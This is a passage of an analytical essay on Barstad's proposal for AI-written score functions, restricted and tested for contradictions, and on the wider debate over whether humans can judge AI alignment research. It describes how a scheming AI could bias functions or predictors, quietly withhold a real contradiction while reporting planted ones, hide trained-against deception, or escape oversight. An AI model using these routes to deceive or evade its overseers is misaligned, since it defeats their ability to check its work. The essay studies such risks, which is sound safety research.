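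Together, these restrictions would stop the rigged function, because its rule against not-X needs information that the function does not receive, as well as either a building block that names a conclusion or a question that detects one. The restrictions do much less against bias that consists only of permitted settings.

### Contradictions between score functions

Suppose the function builder lets AIs choose whose agreement to count. One AI submits the strict function. Another submits an office function, which counts only people with long experience of office work. Like the strict function, it has a 95% threshold and bans undefined terms. Most of these people believe that deleting a shortcut deletes the file it points to. They would accept every step of a network for not-X, even after the AI has added a definition of "remove", but only 90% of them would accept step X4 of the network for X.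 The office function therefore passes not-X and rejects X, while the strict function does the opposite. Neither function contradicts itself on X or has a rule that mentions P.

Barstad's second-level test looks for pairs like this. Let F be the set of score functions that obey the restrictions, have low wiggle room and get a high second-level score. The restrictions fail on X if

- F contains a function f that gives a high score to some network for X; and
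- F contains a function g that gives a high score to some network for not-X.

People who find such a pair learn that the restrictions leave an AI enough freedom to choose the winner, but they do not learn which function is wrong. They should therefore not rely on a conclusion about X just because some permitted function supports it.

People may also be unsure how strict to make the restrictions, so Barstad would have them try many sets and look for patterns. If the restrictions work as intended, Barstad expects stricter ones to make the surviving functions agree more. Functions that get all the checkable questions right should also agree on the questions that nobody can check. If the restrictions don't work, people should find, for many claims, some permitted functions that support the claim and others that reject it.

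The second of these patterns would be stronger evidence. Agreement would grow somewhat whatever the truth, because removing functions can remove contradictions but not create them. A fair test would compare this growth with the growth from removing the same number of functions at random. Agreement on uncheckable questions has no such trivial explanation, although the functions could still agree because they rely on the same mistaken people.

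Barstad also states an easily proved principle. If people have good reason to think that at least one function in a set is reliable, and all the functions in the set give the same output for some input, they can trust that output without knowing which function is reliable. The reliable function's output is correct, and the other outputs match it. This is probably Barstad's best answer to the circularity objection, because it does not require trust in any particular function or in the AI that wrote it.

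But the second-level test is weaker than this principle, because a score function can pass neither X nor not-X. Suppose the strict function is the reliable one, but careful reviewers give step X4 only 94%, so the strict function passes neither. The office function passes not-X. F then contains no contradiction on X, and the false conclusion, not-X, is the only one with support. People could avoid this by accepting a conclusion only when every function in F supports it, but then one overly cautious function could leave them with no answer.

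### A bowl that leaks only on Sundays

Barstad compares a biased score function to a bowl that is watertight except on Sunday afternoons, which seems harder to make than a bowl that never leaks. To deceive, the function must reject false conclusions on a huge range of subjects, or rival AIs will expose its contradictions, but still accept a few particular falsehoods and reject the corresponding truths.

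The analogy supports a more precise claim. Let A be the best second-level score of any reliable function, and B the best score of any function that is reliable except about X.

- If A is greater than B, competition favours the reliable function.
- If A equals B, both functions are in the high-scoring set, and a thorough second-level test finds them contradicting each other on X.
- If B is greater than A by enough to keep reliable functions out of the set, people may be misled without any warning.

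So a deceptive function has to be easier to make than a reliable one, not just as easy, by the standards that people have set. Barstad adds that truths are connected. An argument about software usually has consequences for what other programs will output, and people can run those programs to check. AIs would earn points for high-scoring arguments whose conclusions are shown to be false by a safe and easy test, and the AI that wrote the score function would lose points.

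This argument works well against faults that an AI has to add deliberately, but it is less convincing when the fault is already in the human judgements. People have misconceptions before any AI tries to exploit them, so a function that simply counts careful reviewers will inherit their mistakes without any extra code. A function that avoids one of these mistakes may need another rule to discount certain people or certain kinds of step. A reward for short code would then favour the function that inherits the mistake. In the toy example, people could catch the mistake by deleting a shortcut and looking for the file. They could not safely run the equivalent test for a claim about how an AI will behave once it has escaped all supervision.

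### The asymmetry Barstad claims

Barstad's claim is about how AIs are trained, not that they are more honest when they write score functions than when they answer questions. AI developers train systems by *gradient descent*, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in many small steps to improve its score. To train an AI this way to answer X correctly, developers need to score its answers, which they can't do directly if they can't tell whether X is true. They can train an AI to write score functions without knowing whether X is true, because they can measure code length, reach, contradictions found and errors on checkable claims.

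This simple version of the asymmetry is not enough. Developers can define a score for answers they can't check, and in RLHF they do so by predicting human approval. But people sometimes approve of wrong answers, and a second-level score could similarly favour score functions that only look reliable. Barstad therefore needs the further claim that the score functions with the highest second-level scores track reliable judgements.

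A score may work better for functions than for answers. An answer to X is a single output, and if nobody can check it, an error may go unnoticed. A score function gives results on thousands of claims, many of them with known answers, and the restrictions make it hard for the function to treat X differently. Its record on the checkable claims is therefore evidence about its result on X, but only to the extent that X resembles those claims.

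Barstad can therefore deny premise 4 of the circularity objection, that any grounds for trusting the help would also be grounds for trusting the AI's answers. Good results on known cases, combined with restrictions on what the function can do, are grounds for trusting a short program. They are weaker grounds for trusting a free-form answer from the large, unrestricted AI that wrote the program, even if that AI also has a good record on known cases, because it could have recognised them.

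### Wentworth's objections

Wentworth, who doubts more generally that people can outsource work they cannot judge, skimmed the proposal and did not see how it addressed the problem. He objected that the whole scheme fails if people lack the expertise to assess the steps of an argument, which they may not even realise. Barstad answered that the objection was too general, because whether people can assess the steps depends on which people and which steps. The scheme needs a score function to estimate when people are reliable, using facts about the person, the step and the person's confidence, so people do not have to know this themselves. It also needs a search for contradictions to expose the function if it fails.

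Wentworth then objected that a rule against rewarding contradictions is not enough to make a score function reward truth. Barstad agreed, calling consistency necessary but not sufficient. Wentworth's next question matters more, because the restrictions have to ensure what consistency doesn't. He asked why restrictions written by people who don't understand what they are doing would make a consistent score function more trustworthy.

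Part of Barstad's answer is that the restrictions concern the form of score functions, not the subject of the arguments. This seems right, if incomplete. A medical researcher who doesn't know whether a drug works can still see that patients and doctors should not know who received it. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about computational complexity can see that a score function should not check whether an argument concludes that P ≠ NP.

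But the people who write the restrictions also need to understand how human judgement goes wrong, and Wentworth's question is harder to answer on this point. They would know about leading questions and ambiguous words, but not about a way of fooling people that only a superintelligent AI has discovered. If that method works within their templates and building blocks, they would have no reason to forbid it.

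Barstad's other answer is that people can test their restrictions by rewarding the AIs for finding permitted score functions that contradict each other. The restrictions could mislead people undetected only if they blocked deception on most subjects but made it unavoidable on a few. Barstad thinks all or most of the restrictions would need to fail in the same specific, improbable way.

The probability that all the restrictions fail together depends on whether their failures have a common cause. Suppose each of ten restrictions has a 20% chance of letting a certain bias through. If the failures are independent, all ten will fail about once in ten million cases. If there is also a 5% chance that some human misconception gets past all ten, the total risk is about 5%, and adding another ten restrictions would barely change it. Human misconceptions are a very plausible common cause, since every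 restriction in Barstad's scheme relies on predicted human judgement to judge each step.

Wentworth also accepted that a superintelligent AI could state the conditions under which people are hard to fool, but asked how anyone could get it to state them, or tell whether it had done so accurately. Barstad replies that the AI would instead submit a score function that uses these conditions, and would be scored on how well the function worked. This would get the AI to reveal what it knows, provided that using that knowledge honestly is the best way to earn points. The function's accuracy would still have to be judged by looking for contradictions and testing it on cases that can be checked.

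Wentworth also saw no way to check that the system was asking the right questions. Barstad was not sure which questions Wentworth meant, and claimed to have an answer for every interpretation but did not give them. Barstad was less confident that AIs could split arguments into steps that people can judge, and counted this among the main reasons for uncertainty about the scheme. However, Barstad stressed that this is easier than dividing work among a group of people, because here people only have to check the pieces, not produce them.

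Wentworth's last complaint was that the proposal has too many pieces and needs simplifying more than clarifying. Barstad said this might well be right, but suspected that readers lacked some of the background. Each piece addresses a known way to cheat, but having so many is also a practical problem, because developers would have to build all of them correctly and a mistake in one might undo the others. For example, an outside program meant to strip content from an argument might leave in a clue to the argument's conclusion.

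### Steiner's remark about the score function

Steiner's first impression, before reading everything, was that the scheme relies heavily on the score function. Barstad agreed. The function determines which kinds of argument are allowed, how the AI may present them, and how much weight each person's judgement gets. Steiner had also written about people adding "epicycles" to their proposals, a reference to the extra circles astronomers once used to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. Barstad explained that the criticism here might be that the scheme hides the problem inside the score function, because anyone who could write a function that separates good arguments from bad ones would already have more or less solved alignment.

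Barstad rejects this and describes a series of attempts that doesn't require a solution at the start. People first write a score function from their own standards of good argument, and AIs look for wiggle room. If they find some, people let AIs propose better functions, but only within restrictions. People then test whether an AI can choose in advance which claims a permitted function will favour. If it can, the restrictions are too loose and people revise them. This is a reasonable way to make progress on a function that nobody could write at the first attempt.

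Steiner's remark is still a fair description of where the difficulty lies. Barstad can show how people would find out that a score function is bad, but not that a good one exists within restrictions that people would think of. If none exists, the process may keep finding contradictions until the restrictions are so strict that the surviving functions pass almost nothing, or it may stop at a function whose faults nobody has exposed.

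A related objection is that contradictions are not always a bad sign, because there can be good arguments on both sides of a question, as there often are in law and history. Barstad responds by distinguishing arguments that move someone towards a conclusion from arguments that demonstrate that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Barstad wants argument networks to consist almost entirely of demonstrations, with a few softer steps allowed. A network can still handle uncertainty, but it must do so explicitly, with a conclusion such as "given these rules for weighing evidence, X is more likely than not". The scheme therefore excludes many good arguments, and much of the reasoning people now use to judge whether an AI is safe.

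### Errors that all reviewers share

The three sources of low wiggle room do not cover every case. If even the most careful reviewers have the misconception about shortcuts, the strict function can pass not-X and reject X, which leaves no wiggle room on X. The function then doesn't track reliable judgements, even though it contains no intelligence and its code has no bias towards any conclusion. Restrictions on the code don't remove the bias, because it comes from the reviewers.

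The second-level test does not help either. If every group of reviewers has the same misconception, all the permitted functions support not-X whichever group is chosen, and their agreement looks like success. Asking people how confident they are may make matters worse, because they can feel completely certain of a misconception that everyone shares.

Tests on checkable claims are the only part of the scheme that could reveal such an error. They would catch shortcuts and many mistakes about mathematics and software, where a false belief quickly leads to a wrong prediction. An error gets through every test if reviewers share it, it consistently favours one side, and it has no consequences that anyone can check safely. Nobody knows how common such errors are, but they seem unlikely in elementary arithmetic and quite possible in judgements about minds very different from our own.

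### What a failed search for contradictions shows

Even without shared errors, people could rarely search every possible argument, so they would rely on AIs' reports that they had looked for contradictions and found none. How much such a report should reassure people depends on how likely the AIs were to find and report a contradiction if there was one. Suppose people initially see a 50% chance that a score function has wiggle room on some claim, and the AIs then report finding no contradiction.

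| Chance that the AIs would find and report existing wiggle room | Probability of wiggle room after they report none |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

Barstad recognises this dependence, saying in a reply to Wentworth that people can establish whether wiggle room is low if they are good enough at gradient descent and know that they are. The second condition is harder to meet. People could estimate the chance in the left-hand column by planting contradictions in some score functions and counting how many the AIs find. But an AI that wanted to protect one false conclusion could report every planted contradiction and keep quiet about a real one. People would then estimate a 99% chance of detection when the chance of the AI reporting the real contradiction was close to zero.

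One advantage of Barstad's proposal is that a single pair of contradictory arguments is enough to expose a faulty score function. People can give the same request to many AIs built in different ways, and only one has to find the pair and report it. If five AIs search independently and each has a 50% chance of success, there is about a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance would be much lower if the AIs had similar blind spots or all had a reason to stay silent. People have to judge from the AIs' behaviour whether either is true, except in special cases where computer scientists can prove that a check works whatever the AIs do.

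### Where the need for trust returns

The outside predictors are the most obvious place for bias to enter. The restrictions keep the score function short by moving nearly all the complexity into the predictors, which may be complex enough to contain both intelligence and bias. The predictors also have to read the text of each step to predict how a person will react to it. They therefore have access to the subject, even if the score function that uses their numbers does not.

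Suppose a predictor predicts that 97% of careful reviewers will agree with the false step N3, when the true figure is 38%, and that 60% will agree with the true step X4. Every permitted score function that uses this predictor will reject X and may pass not-X. These score functions will agree with each other because they rely on the same false numbers. The second-level test compares score functions, so it can't detect a fault in a component they share.

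Barstad's design does make such a fault harder to hide. The predictor evaluates N3 on its own and may be unable to tell that it belongs to an argument about P. If the predictor lies about shortcuts in general, the lies will affect many other arguments, making contradictions and failed predictions more likely. But the predictor may easily recognise the important steps when they are about an unusual subject, such as the design of one particular AI.

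Barstad lists further ways to make a predictor reveal hidden exceptions. One is to reward predictors for sharing code with programs whose outputs people can check completely, such as theorem provers and game players. Barstad compares hiding an exception to building a car that fails only under certain conditions. This is harder if the builder has to use parts that also go into thoroughly tested vehicles, and harder still if somebody else makes the steering wheel. Another is to reward functions in which no AI can tell, from the information a subroutine receives, whether people can test the current case.

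Some of this could be tested on questions whose answers people can check. They would hold back some of the answers, run the competition on the others, and then see whether the winning functions are also right about the held-back answers. Barstad proposes repeating this with different, partly random divisions to learn which scoring rules can be trusted beyond the cases they cover. The results would be evidence about the central claim, that functions that score high in testable cases also tend to be reliable elsewhere. The weakness is that people can still check the held-back answers, and a capable AI might notice this.

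The other place is the assumption that AIs try to earn as many points as they can on every request. The AIs could still have bad aims. A system that always maximised its score would deceive people if that earned it more points, and Barstad's scheme is meant to ensure that it doesn't. But the assumption does require that the system never give up points on one request for some other purpose. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* calls such systems *myopic*, meaning that they care only about the current request.

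Checking that an AI is myopic runs into the original problem. People can observe that it does its best in thousands of ordinary competitions, but an AI with longer-term aims would behave the same way until it received a request that mattered to those aims. Barstad reports having thought a lot about how to obtain functions that never deliberately miss a chance to expose wiggle room, and offers in the comments to discuss ideas. The argument against circularity assumes such functions are available.

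People would still have to trust that predictors are accurate about certain human reactions, and that at least one competent AI would expose a contradiction if it could, but they would not have to trust an AI's answer to X. These two assumptions are narrower than assuming that an AI is honest in general, and people can test each of them in many cases. The circularity objection is therefore wrong that trust in the help must amount to trust in the answers, but it is right that the scheme depends on AI behaviour in cases that people cannot test.

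### The remaining assumptions

Barstad's argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. **A reliable function is available.** At least one function that obeys the restrictions tracks reliable judgements, and it has enough reach to settle the questions people care about.
2. **Reliability wins.** No function with built-in bias or intelligence of its own gets a second-level score high enough to push the reliable functions out of consideration.
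3. **Shared errors show up.** When the most careful reviewers all make the same mistake, it leads to a contradiction or to a false prediction that people can check safely.
4. **The predictors hold up under pressure.** They are accurate about steps that nobody has shown to real people, including those that a capable AI has chosen because the predictor overrates them.
5. **Somebody searches in earnest.** For every important claim, at least one AI is able to find any contradiction that exists and reports what it finds.
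6. **Important arguments can be split.** People can judge the steps one at a time, without losing sight of a flaw that appears only when they read several together.
7. **The box holds.** The AIs can't manipulate the people who run the tests, tamper with the scores or escape while the work is going on.

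## Whether judging is easier than producing

Barstad's claim that people can safely score AI-written score functions is a special case of the more familiar idea that judging work is easier than doing it. From 2022 onwards, AI safety researchers debated this idea in blog posts and comments, mostly to work out whether AI systems could do alignment research for them. They did not reach agreement, but they identified fairly precisely where they disagree.

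### Leike's strong and weak claims

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that people could aim for a "minimal viable product" rather than solve alignment once and for all. This would be an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable successors. For this to work, people have to recognise good research when an AI gives it to them.

When critics doubted this, Leike separated two claims. The strong claim is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals matters much less, because developers can spend more on computing to generate more of them. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them good. A harsh reviewer who rejects all the bad ones and nine of the good ones is left with one good proposal. A generous reviewer who accepts all 10 good ones and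 only 1% of the bad ones is left with about 20, roughly half of them bad.

If the strong claim were true, RLHF should in principle be enough to train the first AI of this kind. Leike thought the strong claim was probably false, but he was fairly optimistic about the weak claim, which is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

If the strong claim is true, premise 1 of the circularity objection is false for alignment research, because people can judge that research without help. The weak claim is compatible with premise 1, but the improvement in judgement comes from AI assistants, so anyone who relies on the claim still has to explain why the assistance is any good.

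### The counting argument

Wentworth objected that training an AI to write proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. To show how bad this could be, Wentworth imagined every possible ten-page document. Some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and some of those would actually be good. With so many possible documents, each additional complicated requirement exponentially reduces the number that qualify. Documents that look good and are good should therefore be exponentially rarer than documents that look good.

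Another participant gave illustrative numbers for this. There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, 2^200 look like promising alignment proposals, and 2^100 are correct. A random promising-looking proposal would have about a 1 in 10^30 chance of being correct. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so finding a correct proposal among the promising-looking ones takes another 100 bits, which can't come from selecting proposals that look promising.

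Longer review would help. The same participant guessed that 2^300 proposals might pass the quick checks used in training, 2^250 might survive a day of thought by Paul Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and debate, and 2^150 might survive five years of his thought. By these invented figures, about 10^15 persuasive proposals would remain for every correct one after the five years.

Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to human authors. If it were sound, almost everything that people write to look like good alignment research would be persuasive and bad, which Christiano considered partly true. The argument's conclusion also doesn't depend on how clever the author is, and barely depends on how good the reviewer is until the reviewer is almost perfect. Christiano took this as a sign that the argument was disconnected from what matters, and suggested thinking instead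 about how well people could delegate research to human sociopaths.

Wentworth answered that the count leaves out an advantage human authors have. They can observe their own thinking, so they can trust the process behind a proposal as well as the proposal itself. They can also show colleagues how they reached it, and a whole train of thought would be harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI may think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a human-style explanation than to give a real one.

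Christiano's objection to relying on the count seems right, because what matters is how hard it is for a particular author to find a good proposal compared with a deceptive one. There are far more ways to build a box that looks like a pocket calculator than one that calculates, but the calculators in shops work because their designers don't pick at random from convincing boxes. Christiano thought that deception is easier when the review is short, but that good work soon becomes easier than deception as the review gets longer and includes well-informed critics, though how soon depends on the kind of work.

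Wentworth's argument still supports the narrower conclusion that if reviewers can't tell two proposals apart, selecting harder for their approval won't favour the better one. Something else has to favour it, such as the motives of the proposal's author or a test that doesn't depend on approval. Another participant suggested training AIs to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for approval, which would avoid the additional pressure to fool reviewers. But imitation would reproduce the errors in that research, and it may not make an AI better than the people it imitates.

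### Programs that halt

Later in 2022, Wentworth gave an example in which producing is easier than judging. Anyone who knows a little programming can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Wentworth argued that the usual intuition that judging is easier comes from the P versus NP problem, which concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

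Christiano compared this to asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". The customer needs neither, because they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back a program if they can't tell whether it halts, and ask for one that more obviously does.

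Wentworth thought this would not work against an adversary, who would look for a program that seems obvious but isn't. Claims about all cases are hard to prove. To show that a program is secure, someone has to rule out every input an attacker might try, because a single one that works is enough for an attack.

Christiano agreed that this favours the attacker, but argued that judging would become easy again if AI assistants looked for security flaws and people only had to check their reports. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. Christiano had looked at some entries in the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

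The lack of counterexamples did not reassure Wentworth, because people would mostly fail to notice a flaw that they couldn't recognise. Wentworth also mentioned juries, whose unreliability suggests that ordinary people can miss a real fault in one side's case even when the other side's lawyer points it out. This is weak evidence, since juries also go wrong when courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them. Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take a person 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and settling disputed cases by having someone attack the program.

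Another participant observed that people who have confirmed and fixed every reported flaw still need a reason to believe that none remain. So even if flaws are easier to check than to find, that doesn't necessarily make safety easier to establish.

How much that matters depends on the harm a missed flaw would do. Wentworth said that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that few people would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That is a good answer for work that people can repeat or correct, but a poor one for a decision to release an AI that might be impossible to recall.

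### Cryptography and philosophy

Leike had warned that if evaluating alignment proposals is no easier than writing them, people will struggle to convince others to use even the good ones. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, feared instead that people would be too easy to convince. Informal arguments can look good despite hidden flaws, and Dai thought the histories of philosophy and cryptography showed how readily people accept such flawed arguments. Formalizing the arguments helps less than it seems to, because somebody still has to argue informally that the formal definitions capture what people care about.

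Christiano had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and that recognising an attack, or a good argument that a formal definition is inadequate, is easier than thinking of it. Dai compared the effort spent on learning to judge ciphers with the effort spent on designing AES, a very widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers had to spend decades learning which attacks a cipher must resist before AES could be designed. Dai guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps 10% as much effort as acquiring the knowledge. Even then, nobody knew how to prove that AES was secure. If people ever did learn to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, Dai expected that finding one would be trivial compared with learning to recognise it.

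Part of this disagreement is about what counts as judging. Christiano compares the effort of assessing one cipher with the effort of inventing one, for people who already know what to look for. Dai also counts the effort of learning what to look for, which people do once and then draw on for every later cipher. Christiano's comparison is more useful for a mature field, but people have not yet done most of the learning they need to make judgements about superintelligent AI, so Dai's is closer to their situation.

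Christiano also thought that many of the famous failures in cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps, which people would have investigated if AI had made the labour cheap. Dai accepted some of Christiano's points, but thought that cryptography was easier than alignment and that philosophy was a closer comparison to alignment.

### Where each side thinks judging is easy

Christiano and Wentworth agree about more fields than their argument suggests. Both accept that judging is much easier than producing in large parts of mathematics, physics and computer science. Christiano also accepts that judging is not much easier in fields that rest on complicated judgements, and he puts alignment research somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches.

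Wentworth argues that the easy cases are easy to judge because they have robust mathematical definitions, and points out that even in physics, evaluation becomes difficult when nobody has formulated the phenomenon well. On this view, alignment is hard to judge because it does not yet have such definitions. Christiano draws a different conclusion, because people can also recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one.

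Judging work can be hard even in fields where it is usually easier than producing it, such as mathematics. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, which was an honest mistake.

A product can be easy to judge in one respect and hard in another. Someone who couldn't build a chair can tell at once whether it holds their weight. Wentworth pointed out that they may not notice that the chair, desk and screen together hold their neck at a bad angle. Their neck hurts hours later, and they may not realise why. People can easily outsource work on the properties they can check, but these often don't include all the properties that matter.

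This also complicates the agreement about computer science. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that AI systems can now write complex programs without much difficulty, and that reliably verifying those programs has become harder than producing them, because any automatic check is only a proxy for what people intended. It is still easy to check whether a program passes a given set of tests, but a program can pass them without doing what its users want.

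### Earning trust on checkable tasks

If people can't judge a piece of research directly, they might judge the AI that wrote it by its work on tasks they can check. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed this as a way for developers to "pass the buck" to AIs, letting them take over safety research when human oversight no longer adds much.

Clymer set two conditions. First, the AIs must be more capable than the researchers they replace at everything the work requires. Developers could test this by, for example, removing a year of safety research from the training data and seeing whether the AIs rediscover its results. Second, the AIs must be at least as trustworthy as those researchers, meaning that they will behave as well after testing as they did during it. Clymer expected this to be harder to establish, but thought that an AI would probably continue to behave well if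 it had done so in similar circumstances and was not pretending to be aligned.

Years of research are not much like any test that developers could feasibly run, so Clymer suggested moving from short tasks to long ones in small steps. In one deliberately simple version, people train an AI to do what a top researcher would do in three months. Copies of this AI then build and check one that can do six months of such work, which builds one that can do a year, and so on. After eight doublings, the AI could do 64 years of work. If each step had an independent 95% chance of preserving the AI's good behaviour, all eight would succeed only about 66% of the time. Clymer hoped that errors would not accumulate like this, because each generation would look for faults and correct them.

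Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI whose arguments they are right to trust. Suppose a foundation runs a contest for essays on its own mistakes, and its judges always give the prize to an essay that tells them not to worry. It isn't clear how an AI trained on those verdicts would form better opinions than the judges. Clymer answered that developers should train AIs to imitate how reasonable people improve their opinions in response to evidence, rather than to repeat people's current opinions. This is a better target, but the judges would still have to recognise a reasonable change of mind, and this foundation's judges might not.

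Wentworth raised a similar problem. Much of the AIs' ability would come from training on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Wentworth saw no reason to assume that good results on these would carry over to questions that nobody can check. Clymer replied that developers would also train the AIs on tasks that are hard to check, and that most of the disagreement was about this last stage of training.

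Another critic asked what developers should do when a test catches an AI planning to deceive them. If they train the AI until the test stops finding such plans, they may only have taught it to hide them better. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using another to check whether the deception is gone. This could work for a while, but each time developers change the training in response to the second method's results, that method becomes a little less independent.

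An AI could also fail outside its tests without having pretended to be good. One participant imagined a kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of a country's economy and does a terrible job. The musician's kindness was real, but running an economy takes other abilities.

Bowkis and colleagues state the difficulty more generally. Suppose developers want an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They can't easily score the design, so they train the AI on a task that seems closely related, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may learn to predict bad tests accurately. To find out whether the training has carried over to designing experiments, developers would have to score the AI's design, which they still can't easily do.

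Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty and usually recover from their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. In alignment, researchers might not discover a mistake until they have released a dangerous AI and seen how it behaves.

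One response is to trust AIs without verifying their work. People often trust researchers whose work they can't check because those researchers behave predictably and accept correction, and perhaps they could trust AIs for similar reasons. This kind of trust matters most for deciding what should count as misalignment, because there is no independent standard to compare the answer with. Once somebody has set the standard, testing for misalignment is easier to delegate. To trust an AI this way, however, developers would still have to verify that it behaves predictably and accepts correction in situations they haven't tested.

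### What experiments can and can't replace

Barstad's scheme relies heavily on experiments to show that AI-written programs work. *Automation collapse*, which Irving co-wrote at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, examines how much such experiments can reduce people's need to understand what an AI has done.

In the simplest kind of automation, people devise a method for making AI safe, satisfy themselves that bad details can't ruin it, and let AIs fill in the details. In a more ambitious kind, AIs devise the method and people check it only by testing the systems it produces. *Automation collapse* argues that the ambitious kind gives people no more assurance than the simple kind. The AI researcher, the tools it may use and the tests people apply together form one large method for producing safe AI. People designed this method, so they still need an argument that the tests would catch an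 unsafe result.

People could instead read and check the AI's new methods and its reasons for thinking they work. This avoids relying on tests alone, but it requires the kind of judgement that Leike and Wentworth disagreed about.

Automation can still save a lot of work, but an automated plan deserves as much scrutiny as a human-written one. *Automation collapse* recommends asking whether a more restricted version of the plan would do the same job. A person who can explain why the tests would catch a bad result may be able to use that explanation to design a simpler system, with weaker AIs and fewer ways to go wrong. Barstad's restrictions on score functions follow the same reasoning.

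### Carlsmith's way around the regress

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest, so automating alignment research may not require solving alignment first, even though it seems to.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For some research, they can check whether a number has improved, such as a model's score on a benchmark. In most of science, they have to interpret results, but they can use experiments and mathematics to test their interpretations. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue about the question. People have a good record of reaching agreement in the sciences and a much weaker one in conceptual research.

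A lot of alignment research consists of experiments on AI systems, and Carlsmith expects people to evaluate this experimental work about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. They could therefore automate it first. The AIs would run many experiments on ways to supervise AI, and people would use the best methods to automate conceptual alignment research. This isn't circular in principle, because people might be able to build an AI that does alignment research without first doing a lot of it themselves, as they might with physics.

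For such experiments, Carlsmith suggests that developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes.

The first step now has some support. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had developed ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the agents improved scores on safety benchmarks without making the model less capable. Their best method also worked in a separate audit over several turns of conversation and on a model 4.5 times larger, and it beat ideas from experienced researchers. This is good evidence that AIs can do alignment research when progress can be measured numerically, but much weaker evidence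 that they can decide whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

People would also have to judge from the combined experimental results whether the AI is safe enough to trust with conceptual research. Carlsmith accepts that this judgement is itself partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that people can make it without major conceptual advances or a lot of AI help. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because ten papers that each support a model's safety could all be misleading if they rely on the same wrong theory of how models work.

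The plan also becomes riskier if the AIs are *scheming*, meaning that they covertly pursue power or some other aim that people would not accept. Carlsmith points out that people usually judge work by both its content and what they know about its source. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would prove very little. When an AI may be scheming, its past behaviour is poor evidence about its motives, so people must rely much more on checking the work itself. Carlsmith considers it very dangerous to use such an AI for alignment research, and would do so only as a temporary measure.

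### The asymmetry that Barstad needs

Barstad assumes from the start that the AI may be scheming, so the scheme can't rely much on the AI's good record. It also needs a different asymmetry from the one that Leike, Wentworth and Christiano debated. For a question X, let

- G be the difficulty of producing a correct answer to X;
- J be the difficulty of judging whether a given answer to X is correct;
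- S be the difficulty of judging whether a score function is reliable enough to settle X.

The debate was mostly about whether judging work is easier than producing it. Barstad needs it to be easier to decide which human judgements can be trusted than to judge the work itself, at least on questions where judging the work is too hard for people. Neither claim implies the other.

In Sudoku, J is less than G because checking a completed grid takes a minute and solving the puzzle takes longer. But somebody who receives a program that supposedly recognises correct grids, and doesn't trust its author, has a harder job, so S is greater than J. The program has to be right about every grid, and a hidden exception for one of them could survive millions of tests.

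Medical tests can show the reverse. Judging a colleague's diagnosis of an early disease in a patient with no symptoms may be no easier than making the diagnosis, in which case J is about as large as G. But researchers can assess a blood test for the disease by trying it on 1,000 people whose condition later became clear, then use it on patients whom no doctor could diagnose by examination. S is then less than J, although people have no general advantage in judging diagnoses.

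Barstad wants score functions to be like blood tests, but a good record isn't enough to make them so. If a function makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen checkable claims, people can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar claims is below about 1%. The same would be true of an AI that answered 300 such questions directly and correctly. But a blood test can't detect which patients belong to the trial and give accurate results only for them, and Barstad's restrictions are meant to give score functions the same property.

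Wentworth's halting example shows why the restrictions are necessary. A reliable score function has to resist every argument an AI might write, so judging an arbitrary function means judging a claim about all cases. Barstad's function builder works like Christiano's answer about the pile of sand, because people can refuse any function whose behaviour is too hard to assess and ask for a simpler one.

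The counting argument is also weaker when only a small set of functions is permitted. If there are 1,000 functions and people know that at least one is reliable, they need at most 10 more bits of information to identify a reliable one, not 100. They might get those bits by testing every function.

Barstad's test for contradictions has another advantage over the bug reports that Christiano discussed. A person may have to understand a bug to check a report of it, but they can check a contradiction between two high-scoring arguments without finding the flaw in either. They only need to confirm that the conclusions contradict each other, which is usually easy when they are X and not-X. Wentworth's worry about jurors who can't follow a correct explanation therefore mostly doesn't apply.

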